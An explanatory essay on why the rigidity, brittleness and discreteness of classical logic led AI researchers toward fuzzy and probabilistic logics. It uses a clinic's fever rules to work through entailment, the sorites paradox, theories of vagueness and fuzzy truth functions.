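# Why classical logic's rigidity, brittleness and discreteness led AI to fuzzy and probabilistic logics

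## What are the three complaints about classical logic?

Classical logic, the logic of most textbooks, comprises propositional and first-order logic, in which every sentence is either true or false, never both. It was the first general language that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers proposed for representing knowledge in a machine. Many researchers later turned to other formal languages, especially fuzzy logic, in which a sentence can be true to a degree, and probabilistic logics, in which sentences carry probabilities. A common explanation for this move is three complaints about classical logic: that it is rigid, brittle and discrete.

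The relevant branch of AI is knowledge representation and reasoning. Its practitioners store what a system knows about a domain as a set of sentences, called a knowledge base, and keep the procedures that draw conclusions from those sentences separate. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto that grew out of a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, calls this the declarative approach. The sentences describe the domain without specifying how they will be used.

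### Sentences, worlds and entailment

Suppose that the staff of a small clinic want a computer to reason about flu. They write down two rules and one observation:

- Everyone with flu has a fever.
- A fever is a temperature above 38.0 °C.
- The thermometer shows 38.1 °C for a patient named Ann.

Propositional logic, the simpler part of classical logic, starts from atoms, which are sentences with no internal logical structure, such as "Ann has flu" and "Ann has a fever". Connectives ("not", "and", "or", "if … then") build compound sentences from atoms. A truth table gives the truth value of a compound sentence for every combination of truth values of its parts. The table for the first rule, applied to Ann alone, has four rows.

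| Ann has flu | Ann has a fever | If Ann has flu, then Ann has a fever |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The last two rows puzzle many newcomers. Logicians count the rule as true in both because a patient without flu cannot break a rule about patients with flu, whether or not she has a fever.

Each row is also a possible world, one complete way things could be. (Poole and Mackworth, in the section *Propositions* of their AI textbook, use the word "interpretation".) When the staff store the rule, they rule out the second row, where the rule is false. Ann has a fever in two of the three remaining worlds but not in the other, so nothing follows about whether she has one. If the staff now add "Ann has flu", only the first row remains. Ann has a fever in that row, so the knowledge base now entails that she has a fever.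 On the standard definition, which *Bayes Meets Entailment and Prediction* (2020) restates, a set of sentences entails a conclusion if and only if the conclusion is true in every possible world where all the sentences are true.

First-order logic represents the structure inside each atom. It has names for individuals, symbols for their properties and relations, and two quantifiers, "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The clinic's first rule becomes ∀x (Flu(x) → Fever(x)), a single sentence that covers every patient, including future ones. The second becomes ∀x (Fever(x) ↔ Temperature(x) > 38.0), where ↔ means "if and only if". The observation is Reading(Ann) = 38.1.

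These three sentences do not entail that Ann has a fever, because none of them connects a reading with a temperature. The staff need to add a fourth, ∀x (Temperature(x) = Reading(x)), which most people would assume without noticing. Together, the four sentences entail that Ann has a fever. They do not entail that she has flu, because the first rule runs only from flu to fever, and all four sentences could be true if her fever came from some other infection.

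Conclusions of this kind are permanent, a property logicians call monotonicity. Adding a sentence can rule out worlds but never restore one, so whatever holds in all the remaining worlds still holds. If the staff learn that the thermometer had been lying on a radiator and add that fact, the knowledge base still entails that Ann has a fever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), logicians designed classical logics with mathematics in mind. Permanence is an advantage in mathematics because a theorem should remain proven when someone proves another one.

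Many working systems use a restricted form of this language, the logic program, which consists of facts and if-then rules. Programmers write the conclusion of a rule first:

```
flu(ann).
fever(X) ← flu(X).
```

The capital X is a variable, and the rule holds for every X. One procedure for drawing conclusions starts with an empty set and looks for a rule whose conditions are all in the set. It adds that rule's conclusion and repeats the search until it finds nothing new to add. A fact has no conditions, so flu(ann) goes in first. The condition of the second line now holds with Ann in place of X, so fever(ann) goes in, and the procedure stops. In *Propositional Definite Clauses*, Poole and Mackworth prove that the version without variables derives only what the program entails and derives every atom that the program entails. They also warn that the answer "no" means only that the program does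 not settle the question, which would be the case if someone asked the system whether Ben has a fever.

### McCarthy's advice taker

At a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued for storing knowledge as sentences. His paper *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) proposes a program called the advice taker, which would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. Its behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", and the person making them would need to know little or nothing about how the program worked.

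McCarthy began by observing that programmers instruct machines mainly in commands, while people instruct each other mainly in statements of fact, with a few commands to make clear what they want. Commands run faster, but statements have logical consequences and can draw on what the system already knows. The meaning of statements also depends much less on their order, which makes it easy to add more later. For example, a nurse who wants the clinic's system to cover a new illness can add a few sentences without changing the program.

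Logic was also attractive because anyone who can read the language can check what the system takes to be true. Delgrande and colleagues add that such a system can in principle justify its behaviour, for example by showing that a patient was not given an effective drug because of an allergy to that class of drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* explains that first-order logic is complete, meaning that it has a system of deduction that can derive the conclusion of every valid argument. The same rules of deduction therefore work for every subject, from flu to train timetables. McCarthy expected any intelligence to lie in the procedures that choose the premises, not in the deduction routine itself.

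The paper's worked example was a trip from a desk at home to the airport. One premise was that "at" is transitive, so if the desk is at home and home is in the county, then the desk is in the county. In the discussion afterwards, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that if "at" means being in the immediate neighbourhood of something, the rule is false, because it would put everything in the neighbourhood of everything else. He also doubted that "walk to your car" could follow from the premises in any serious sense, since a taxi might be cheaper.

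McCarthy answered that "at" stood only for the relation between a place and a part of it. He replied to the wider worry about sound deduction that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed". This concedes a lot, because the hard part for a clinic is finding premises that are simply true, and the three complaints are mostly about that difficulty.

### Rigid, brittle and discrete

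*Logic meets Probability* (Belle, 2017), a survey by a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, reports three complaints that led people to see logic as the wrong tool. Logic was "rigid" because sentences always evaluate to true or false, "brittle" because sentences in the knowledge base must be true in all possible worlds, and discrete, whereas the errors of a thermometer are continuous. Belle traces these complaints to the uncertainty that pervades almost every domain. Instruments make errors, many generalisations are not categorical (smoking may contribute to cancer without making it certain), and some factors are hidden, including causes that the modeller never considered. Belle goes on to call the complaints a misunderstanding.

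Delgrande and colleagues repeat the list almost word for word but don't define discreteness. They add that these properties "have forced scientists to look at formalisms such as fuzzy and probabilistic logics". Belle helped edit the manifesto, so the two statements are hardly independent.

The complaint about brittleness makes sense if "all possible worlds" means all the worlds that the system has not ruled out. Storing a sentence rules out every world in which it is false, so the system leaves no room for the sentence to be wrong. Taken literally, the definition of brittleness is too strong, because only a tautology, such as "Ann has flu or she does not", is true in all possible worlds, and the sentences in a knowledge base are mostly not tautologies.

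Rigidity is easiest to see in the word "feverish". The clinic's second rule draws a line at 38.0 °C, so a patient at 37.9 has no fever, while patients at 38.1 and 41 have one in exactly the same sense. Nothing in the body changes abruptly at 38.0, and medical bodies draw the line in different places. The patient guide *Flu (Influenza)* gives 38 °C or higher for most adults but allows a lower threshold for frail older people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) use 37.8 °C in their definition of flu-like illness, according to *Point-of-Care Testing as an Influenza Surveillance Tool*. A patient at 37.9 is therefore feverish by one convention and not by another. The staff may choose either line, but they need one to apply the rule in classical logic. The same difficulty appears in Williams College's *Developing a Precise Language*, which includes "Tom is kind of tall" among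 its examples of sentences that perplex because they lack precision.

The clinic's first rule illustrates brittleness because it is false. The CDC's *Signs and Symptoms of Flu* notes that not everyone with flu will have a fever. Exceptions are common. In *Development and validation of clinical prediction models to distinguish influenza*, a study of more than three thousand episodes of respiratory infection, 48.7% of the children and only 19.4% of the adults with laboratory-confirmed flu reported a fever. *Clinical Course, Viral Load, and (Sub)Type of Influenza in Hospitalized Children* covers children in hospital in southern Germany. Of the 127 flu patients whose records showed whether they had a fever, 69 (54.3%) had one.

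*Thermal Image Scanning for Influenza Border Screening* cites a review of experiments in which researchers deliberately infected volunteers, and 35% of those with symptoms had a measured temperature above 37.8 °C. The paper also gives a reason why the rule sounds plausible: flu studies usually admit only patients with flu-like symptoms, including fever, so they overstate how often fever accompanies flu. None of these figures is close to 100%, though they mix reported and measured fevers and so are not strictly comparable.

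If Ben then arrives with confirmed flu and no fever, and the staff add both facts, no possible world satisfies the knowledge base. Because no worlds remain, every sentence is trivially true in all of them, so the knowledge base entails everything, including that Ann has a broken leg. The staff could replace the rule with ∃x (Flu(x) ∧ Fever(x)), "someone has flu and a fever", which is true but implies nothing about Ann.

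Discreteness enters with the fourth sentence, which equates temperature with reading. Ann's reading was 38.1. Her true temperature may be 38.06 or 37.97, and for an ordinary thermometer small errors are more common than large ones. The symbol Fever(Ann) preserves none of this information. Readings of 38.1 and 40.1 lead to the same conclusion, although an error of a tenth of a degree would overturn it in the first case and only an error of more than two degrees could do so in the second.

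Classical logic can mention continuous quantities, as the clinic's second rule does. In *Symbolic Logic meets Machine Learning*, Belle (2020) calls it a common misconception that logic is for discrete properties and probability for continuous ones. Belle grants that formulas are discrete structures, but a formula such as p ∧ (x > 5) joins a yes-or-no proposition to a condition on a real number.

Rigidity concerns truth values, while discreteness concerns what the symbols stand for, and either can occur without the other. "Ann's temperature is above 38.0" is about a continuous quantity but is still either true or false. Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, which the encyclopedia article *Logic, Non-Classical* describes, has a value between true and false, but its symbols can be as coarse as the clinic's.

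### Vagueness and uncertainty

These complaints mix two problems, vagueness and uncertainty. Suppose a perfect instrument puts Ann's temperature at exactly 37.9 °C. Doctors who agree on every fact about her may still hesitate to call her feverish, because the word has no sharp boundary. This is vagueness, and no further measurement will remove it. Uncertainty means not knowing which possible world is the actual one. Ben's cousin, who is coughing but hasn't been tested, either has the virus or does not, and the staff do not know which. A good enough test would remove that uncertainty. "Ann is feverish" can be both vague and uncertain if the thermometer is a poor one.

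Classical logic can represent some uncertainty. If a knowledge base does not settle whether the cousin has flu, it is true in some possible worlds where he has it and in some where he does not, and the system can report that the question is open. It cannot record that one group of worlds is far more likely than the other. Classical logic handles vagueness less well. In each possible world, "feverish" is either true or false of each patient, so a set of worlds can represent ignorance about where the line falls, but not the absence of a line.

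The examples in Belle (the thermometer, smoking and the hidden causes) all involve uncertainty, and none depends on a vague word. The charge of rigidity can therefore be read in two ways, and the short definition, "always evaluate to true or false", does not distinguish them. It can mean that borderline cases need a value between true and false, which fuzzy logic supplies. It can also mean that a system needs some attitude to a sentence between accepting and rejecting it, for which probability is the more natural answer.

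Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, give a more recent list with a similar emphasis. They name three obstacles to McCarthy's programme: the lack of complete knowledge in almost all applications, the difficulty of asserting anything as categorically true, and the need to use sensory data and the statistical patterns in it. The first two belong under brittleness, since they concern missing facts and rules with exceptions. The third overlaps with discreteness but is wider, because it includes learning from data and the size of images and sound. In their example, a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, with one yes-or-no proposition for each pixel, gives 256 propositions and 2²⁵⁶ possible worlds, before anyone has written a rule about what the picture shows. The list does not include vague words, although Belle and Marcus also report a continuing debate among researchers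 who combine logic with neural networks over whether a fuzzy or a probabilistic reading suits such systems better.

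## What replaces true and false when words are vague?

The sorites paradox is an ancient argument that derives a contradiction from the lack of a sharp boundary in words such as "feverish". The usual candidate for its author is Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). The name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one more never seems to make the difference, so it appears that a million grains do not make a heap either.

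### Two hundred small steps

The clinic's version has two premises: 39.00 °C is feverish, and if a temperature is feverish, so is one 0.01 °C lower. The rest of the argument needs only two rules of classical logic. The first is that whatever holds of everything holds of each particular thing. The second, modus ponens, is that B follows from A and "if A, then B".

```
  1.  Feverish(39.00)                           premise
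  2.  ∀x (Feverish(x) → Feverish(x − 0.01))     premise
  3.  Feverish(39.00) → Feverish(38.99)         from 2
  4.  Feverish(38.99)                           from 1 and 3
  5.  Feverish(38.99) → Feverish(38.98)         from 2
  6.  Feverish(38.98)                           from 4 and 5
      …
402.  Feverish(37.00)
```

A temperature of 37.00 °C is normal. If the staff add the fact ¬Feverish(37.00), the knowledge base entails every statement, as it did when Ben arrived with flu and no fever.

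Line 2 relies on what philosophers call tolerance, the idea that some differences are too small to affect whether a word applies. A thermometer that shows tenths of a degree cannot detect a difference of 0.01. Denying line 2 is awkward because in classical logic it amounts to asserting ∃x (Feverish(x) ∧ ¬Feverish(x − 0.01)), which seems to mean that somewhere on the scale a hundredth of a degree separates the feverish from the rest. But that sentence also follows from two undisputed facts, that 39.00 is feverish and 37.00 is not, so anyone who keeps classical logic for the word "feverish" has to accept it.

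Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, avoided the problem by holding that logic does not apply to vague words. W. V. Quine later was willing to give up some ordinary ways of talking to keep the simplicity of classical logic. The clinic's staff do the same when they replace "feverish" with "above 38.0 °C". Line 2 then fails at exactly one step, from 38.01 to 38.00, and no paradox arises. But nurses will keep writing "feverish" in their notes, and a system that reasons from those notes needs an account of what the word means.

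### Keeping the classical laws

Epistemicists hold that "feverish" has a sharp boundary but that nobody can find out where it is. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, wants to keep the two truth values of classical logic, a principle he calls bivalence (Williamson 2016). Suppose that 37.84 is the lowest feverish temperature. Then line 2 is false, because the step from 37.84 to 37.83 leads from a truth to a falsehood.

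On Williamson's account, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but nobody can know all the facts about that use or exactly how they determine the boundary. He also argues that a correct answer at the boundary is too lucky to count as knowledge. If 37.84°C is the lowest feverish temperature, a nurse who calls it feverish is right, but would have said the same of 37.83°C and been wrong. People can know that a temperature is feverish only if slightly lower temperatures are feverish too, so they can never know which feverish temperature is the lowest.

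This view would be very convenient for a knowledge base. Each candidate boundary would belong to a different possible world, so vagueness would become another kind of uncertainty and classical logic would need no repair. But even the view's defenders grant that it is counterintuitive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it adds mysteries, because unknowable patterns of use would fix an unknowable boundary through an unknowable function.

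Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden boundary. Kit Fine gave the classic statement of this view in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). He treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning, in which speakers have left some cases undecided and could decide them in various ways without misusing the word. Suppose one could reasonably draw the line for "feverish" anywhere from 37.5 to 38.3 °C. Each choice is an admissible way of making the word precise. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible choice, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Ann is feverish" is then true at 39.0 °C and false at 37.0 °C. At 37.9 °C it is neither, because a line at 37.8 makes it true and a line at 38.0 makes it false. "Ann is feverish or she is not" is still true at 37.9 °C, because it is true wherever the line is drawn. All the laws of classical logic survive for the same reason.

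Fine's main argument uses a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, yet "the blob is pink and red" is plainly false, because the two words exclude each other. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. No truth table for "and" can yield both results, since the parts are indefinite in both cases. Fine calls such links between borderline cases penumbral connections, and holds that only a theory that considers together all the ways of making a language precise can account for them.

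On this theory, line 2 of the derivation is false because some step crosses the boundary wherever it is drawn. But no particular step crosses every admissible boundary, so no particular conditional is false. Fine thinks people accept line 2 partly because the failing step changes from one sharpening to the next, which leaves no fixed step to examine.

This approach makes "or" and "there exists" behave oddly. If Ann is a borderline case, "Ann is feverish or she is not" is true although neither half is true. "Some temperature is the lowest that counts as a fever" is also true, although it is not true of any particular temperature. Fine defends this with the ambiguous sentence "John went to the bank". Suppose John went to a river bank but not to the kind that holds money. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both readings of "bank", even though each half is false on one of them.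 Williamson also points out that once the language includes "definitely", some familiar patterns of reasoning, such as proof by contradiction, no longer hold without restriction.

List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, give the theory a new kind of support. They treat each way of sharpening the language as a voter and ask how to combine the votes into one verdict. Majority rule fails because it can accept two statements but reject their conjunction. Suppose one doctor calls Ann both feverish and elderly, another calls her only feverish, and a third calls her only elderly. Two of the three accept each statement, but only one accepts both.

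List and colleagues then set out five conditions. The rule must work for any combination of classical verdicts. Whatever follows from overall truths must also be an overall truth. If all the voters agree, their verdict must stand. The verdict on a sentence must depend only on the votes about that sentence, and every voter must be able to make some difference. They prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five. Epistemicism corresponds to a dictatorship, in which one sharpening is correct and the others never count. The theorem poses only a limited threat to degrees of truth, because its framework lets a sentence be only true, false, both or neither. Someone who thinks that "Ann is feverish" is partly true already rejects that framework, so the conditions don't apply to their view.

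### Fuzzy sets

Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, started with classes rather than sentences. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) observes that many of the classes people think with have no precise criterion of membership. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly are not, but starfish and bacteria are ambiguous. A fuzzy set has a membership function that gives each object a grade of membership, which can be any number from 0 to 1. An ordinary set is the special case in which every grade is 0 or 1. For the fuzzy set of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggests a grade of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500.

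A simple membership function for "feverish" rises in a straight line from 0 at 37.0 °C to 1 at 39.0 °C:

feverish(t) = (t − 37) / 2 for t between 37 and 39, with 0 below that range and 1 above it.

A patient at 37.9 is then feverish to degree 0.45, and one at 38.1 to degree 0.55. The clinic's rule of 38.0 counted only the second patient as feverish, whereas these two degrees differ by 0.1.

Zadeh defines three operations on fuzzy sets. An object's grade in the intersection of two sets is the smaller of its two grades, its grade in their union is the larger, and its grade in a set's complement is 1 minus its grade in the set. He stresses that the notion of a fuzzy set is "completely nonstatistical", because the imprecision comes from the lack of a sharp criterion rather than from randomness. In a footnote, he adds that reading the grades as truth values gives a logic with a continuum of truth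 values. Joseph Goguen, a mathematician and computer scientist, developed that idea in 1968 and 1969 under the name "logic of inexact concepts", and Hájek (2005), in *What is mathematical fuzzy logic*, counts this among the milestones of the subject. Goguen proposed infinitely many truth values as an answer to the sorites.

Zadeh later extended this criticism to the languages of AI, arguing in *Knowledge Representation in Fuzzy Logic* that predicate calculus (another name for first-order logic) and Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, cannot represent imprecise knowledge. This is the complaint of rigidity, and unlike Belle's version, it concerns vague words. However, a classical knowledge base can store the membership function above, which is an ordinary function from numbers to numbers, and can prove that its value at 37.9 is 0.45. It cannot treat the sentence "Ann is feverish"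 as true to degree 0.45 and reason from it on that basis.

### "And", "if" and "not" with degrees

That kind of reasoning requires new truth tables. Most fuzzy logics are truth-functional, as classical logic is, so the degree of a compound sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts. But many functions agree with the classical table for "and" at 0 and 1 and differ in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes the usual requirements. The order and grouping of the parts should not matter, raising the degree of a part should never lower the degree of the whole, and joining A to a completely true sentence should leave the degree of A unchanged. A function that meets these requirements is called a t-norm. Zadeh's minimum and ordinary multiplication are both t-norms. So is the Łukasiewicz function, which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, giving 0 if the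 result would be negative. Every continuous t-norm is either one of these three or pieced together from them.

Each of these t-norms has a matching "if-then", called its residuum. If A is true to degree x and B to degree y, the degree of "if A, then B" is the largest number z for which x ∗ z is no greater than y, where ∗ is the t-norm. This is the highest degree the conditional can have while preserving modus ponens, in the sense that combining A with "if A, then B" never gives a higher degree than that of B. "Not A" is defined as "if A, then something completely false", so its degree is found by setting y to 0.

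| Logic | A and B | If A, then B | Not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Product | x · y | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y / x | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 1 − x |

Suppose "38.1 is feverish" has degree x = 0.55 and "37.9 is feverish" has degree y = 0.45. Then "if 38.1 is feverish, then 37.9 is feverish" has degree 0.45 in Gödel logic, about 0.82 in product logic and 0.90 in Łukasiewicz logic. As a check on the last figure, 0.55 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.45, the degree of "37.9 is feverish". The "not" column shows that in Gödel and product logic, "Ann is not feverish" is completely false if Ann is feverish to any degree above 0, so their "not" is a poor match for the ordinary word. Logicians who want one of these t-norms with a gentler negation can add 1 − x as an extra connective.

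### The sorites again

Each step of the derivation lowers the temperature by 0.01 °C and the degree of "feverish" by 0.005. In Łukasiewicz logic, the conditional for a step therefore has degree 1 − 0.005, or 0.995, wherever on the scale the step occurs. A sentence that begins with "for all" takes the greatest lower bound of the degrees of its instances, so line 2 also has degree 0.995. This fits most people's impression that line 2 is almost true.

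Each use of modus ponens then lowers the guaranteed degree of truth by 0.005. The derivation starts at 39.00 with degree 1. Combining 1 with 0.995 guarantees 0.995 for 38.99, and combining that with the next conditional guarantees 0.990 for 38.98. The guarantee falls to 0.5 after 100 steps, at 38.00. After 200 steps it is 1 − 200 × 0.005 = 0, so the derivation establishes nothing about 37.00, even though no step is faulty. Classical logic has no value for "almost true", so it treats 0.995 as 1 and leaves out the loss at each step.

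If the line were an S-shaped curve instead of straight, the conditionals would no longer all have the same degree, but each degree would still be 1 minus the drop at that step, and the drops from 39.00 to 37.00 would still add up to 1.

The other two logics do worse. The first three rows of this table give the degrees of particular conditionals under the membership function above. The last row shows what the derivation guarantees about 37.00 if we instead declare all 200 conditionals true to degree 0.995.

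| | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 39.00 is feverish, so is 38.99 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| If 38.00 is feverish, so is 37.99 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| If 37.01 is feverish, so is 37.00 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantee for 37.00 if every conditional has degree 0.995 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.995 |

In product logic the conditionals become less true as the temperature falls, slowly at first and then steeply. The last is completely false, even though its two temperatures are as close together as any other neighbouring pair. In Gödel logic the conditional for each step is only as true as its second half. Both logics block the paradox because the final step guarantees nothing, but they give line 2 a degree of 0 instead of making it almost true.

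Stipulating that each conditional is true to degree 0.995 does not rescue product or Gödel logic from the paradox. In product logic, multiplying 0.995 by itself 200 times gives 0.367, so a normal temperature would be feverish to at least that degree. The *primer on vagueness*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, states that a chain of Łukasiewicz conjunctions eventually reaches 0, while a chain of products only approaches it. Gödel logic takes the minimum, which does not shrink, so it guarantees that 37.00 is feverish to degree 0.995, and the paradox returns almost in full.

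People who accept degrees of truth disagree about what is wrong with the sorites argument, even when they assign the same degrees to its premises and conclusion. If a valid argument is one that never leads from completely true premises to a less than completely true conclusion, the sorites is valid, and its weakness is a premise that falls just short of complete truth. Kenton Machina proposed a stricter test in 1976, which requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise. The sorites fails that test because its premises are all true to at least 0.995 and its conclusion has degree 0.

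### The laws that fail

Some laws of classical logic no longer hold when truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. The clearest example is a patient at exactly 38.0 °C, for whom "feverish" has degree 0.5. In the table below, A is the sentence "this patient is feverish", "or" takes the larger of two degrees, and the first column uses Zadeh's 1965 operations.

| | Zadeh | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
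|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and not A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The top row shows that the law of excluded middle fails everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not a law under any t-norm, and adding it to the weakest of these logics turns that logic back into classical logic. The middle row shows that a contradiction can be half true under Zadeh's operations, which many people find harder to accept than the failure of excluded middle.

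In the bottom row, Łukasiewicz logic makes "feverish and feverish" completely false of this patient, even though the phrase seems to mean no more than "feverish". This oddity has the same origin as the logic's treatment of the sorites, where the guarantee falls to 0 only because each further use of an almost true premise lowers it. If using a premise twice lowered the guarantee no more than using it once, "and" would have to be the minimum, and the guarantee would stay at 0.995 however often the premise was used. A logic in which the losses accumulate therefore has to give up "A and A equals A".

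Zadeh showed in 1965 that the distributive laws still hold for his operations, and so do De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B". The philosopher Nicholas Smith recovers all of classical logic by changing the definition of validity. As Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, an argument fails Smith's test only if its premises can all have degrees above 0.5 while its conclusion has a degree below 0.5. Excluded middle passes because the larger of x and 1 − x is never below 0.5. The sorites also passes, but Smith reads "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", which gives the conditionals halfway down the scale a degree of 0.5. Line 2 then has degree 0.5 too, so Smith's test sets no lower limit on the degree of a conclusion drawn from it.

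### Where do the numbers come from?

Critics of degrees of truth ask what could make it correct that a patient at 37.9 is feverish to degree 0.45 and not 0.4. The staff objected to drawing one arbitrary line, but they have now fixed a value for every temperature. The 2017 survey *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* describes this false precision as perhaps the main objection to many-valued treatments of the paradox. It quotes the philosopher Rosanna Keefe, who finds it inappropriate to tie a vague word such as "red" to "any particular exact function". Zadeh had conceded part of the point by calling the grades for "much greater than 1" precise but subjective.

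A related worry is that any two numbers between 0 and 1 are either equal or in a definite order, but the things they grade may not be. One reddish patch may be brighter and another more saturated, with no fact about which is redder. Similarly, a patient with a fever and no cough need not be more ill, less ill or exactly as ill as one with a bad cough and no fever. Zadeh noted in 1965, however, that the grades could come from a partially ordered set, in which some pairs have no order.

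One way defenders have answered the charge of arbitrariness is to explain what a degree of truth measures. In 1974 Robin Giles did this with a betting game between two players. Whoever asserts a simple sentence pays the other a dollar if a test of that sentence fails, and the test may give different results on different occasions. For "37.9 is feverish", the test might be to ask a randomly chosen nurse. If 55% of nurses say no, the asserter expects to lose 55 cents. The degree of truth is 1 minus the expected loss in dollars, here 0.45.

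Someone who asserts "if A, then B" has to assert B whenever the opponent asserts A. For "if 38.1 is feverish, then 37.9 is feverish", the asserter expects to pay 55 cents and receive 45, a net loss of 10 cents, so the conditional has degree 0.90. Łukasiewicz logic assigns the same value, and the game matches that logic for all its connectives. The game derives the degrees from what people are disposed to say, but it relies on probabilities to do so, and a sceptic may wonder whether the degrees are anything more than probabilities.

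Another reply is that the exact numbers often do not matter. In Gödel logic, whether a formula is completely true depends only on the order of the degrees of its parts, so any two membership functions that rank the patients the same way are interchangeable. But Gödel logic handles an almost true premise worst. Łukasiewicz logic spreads the loss evenly over the steps because it uses the distances between degrees, and Keefe's objection is about those distances.

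Smith prefers to give up the idea of a single correct function. In his fuzzy plurivaluationism, "feverish" has many acceptable membership functions, and usage doesn't select one of them. *Three-Valued Plurivaluationism and the Higher-Order Vagueness* (Štěpánek, 2019) describes the general idea that vague talk has more than one acceptable interpretation, and distinguishes versions with two truth values, more than two, and a continuum. On Smith's view, the clinic could say that 38.1 is more feverish than 37.9 on every acceptable function, without committing to 0.55 or 0.45. This reply seems the strongest of the three, but its main device comes from supervaluationism, which does without degrees of truth.

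Smith justifies a continuum of truth values with a principle of closeness: if two things are very similar in the respects that matter to a word, then the sentences that apply the word to them should be very close in truth. With only two values, there must be a jump from true to false between some pair of neighbours in the series, which Smith calls a jolt. He argues that a third value does not help, because truth and falsity are so far apart that no value can be very close to both.

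Cobreros and colleagues disagree. They argue that if the middle value means "both true and false", a true sentence and its neighbour with the middle value share something, since both are at least true, and no pair of neighbours jumps from one extreme to the other. They compare the middle value with grey, which shades into black at one end and white at the other. They also point out that Smith's own test of validity separates degrees into only three groups: above 0.5, exactly 0.5 and below 0.5. Their three-valued logic even keeps the tolerance rule as a truth. However, chaining valid steps together no longer always produces a valid argument, so each step of the sorites is valid while the whole argument is not. Smith therefore doesn't need a continuum of degrees to decide which arguments are valid, though it is still useful for a system that must rank patients or respond gradually to a changing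 temperature.

Patients at 39.5 and 41 are both feverish to degree 1, although the second clearly has the higher fever, so "more feverish" cannot simply mean "feverish to a higher degree". Cintula, Grimau and colleagues (2022), in *These degrees go to eleven*, accept that existing fuzzy theories lack a convincing analysis of such comparatives. They offer a new version that includes one, and argue that it keeps what they see as the advantage of fuzzy theories, a genuine solution to the sorites.

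### Borderline cases of borderline cases

The membership function for "feverish" has a corner at each end. A patient at 39.00 is completely feverish, and one at 38.99 is feverish only to degree 0.995. "Completely feverish" therefore has a sharp boundary, which is no more plausible than a sharp boundary for "feverish". Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, meaning that the borderline cases have borderline cases of their own. Three-valued logics have the same problem, since they replace one sharp boundary with two.

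Supervaluationists face this problem too. The range of reasonable lines from 37.5 to 38.3 °C has exact ends, even though "reasonable" is as vague as "feverish". Fine responds by repeating the construction. Where it is unclear which sharpenings are admissible, he considers the admissible sets of sharpenings, then sets of those sets, and so on without end. The resulting hierarchy has no sharp boundary at its top, but it is hard to use, and Williamson argues that truth in such a theory loses properties that people expect it to have. Epistemicism has less trouble with the problem, because on that view people don't know where their own ignorance begins.

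Fine thought that replacing such a hierarchy with the numbers from 0 to 1 would be a serious mistake, because one could no longer say that someone is a *clear* borderline case. Fuzzy logicians can partly answer this objection with a connective they sometimes add, which gives a sentence the value 1 if it is completely true and 0 otherwise. They can then define a borderline case as someone who is neither completely feverish nor completely not feverish, which is completely true of a patient at 37.9. But it is also completely true of a patient at 38.99 and completely false of one at 39.00, so the sharp boundary remains. Smith replies that higher-order vagueness is a different phenomenon from the vagueness that degrees describe and needs its own treatment.

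## Why can one exception or missing fact defeat a logical knowledge base?

Degrees of truth do not help if Ben, who has confirmed flu, has a temperature of 36.8 °C. "Ben has flu" is then completely true and "Ben has a fever" is completely false, so "if Ben has flu, then Ben has a fever" has degree 0 in Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz logic. A "for all" sentence is only as true as its least true instance, so the clinic's rule that everyone with flu has a fever also has degree 0, no matter how many flu patients with fevers the staff have seen.

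People call logic brittle because of cases like Ben's, but they use the word for four different failures. One exception makes a universal rule false. A contradiction anywhere in the knowledge base entails every sentence. A program written for one subject gives absurd answers on another. And a missing fact can leave a question open, with no indication of which answer is more likely. The definition of brittleness that Belle reports fits exceptions and contradictions best.

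### A hundred nearly reliable rules

Storing rules in classical logic means asserting that they are all true together, so even rare exceptions matter when there are many rules. Suppose the clinic has 100 rules, each of which holds for 99% of patients, and that the exceptions are independent. The probability that all 100 hold for the next patient is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For nearly two patients in three, at least one rule is false. With 1,000 such rules, the probability that they all hold is about 1 in 23,000.

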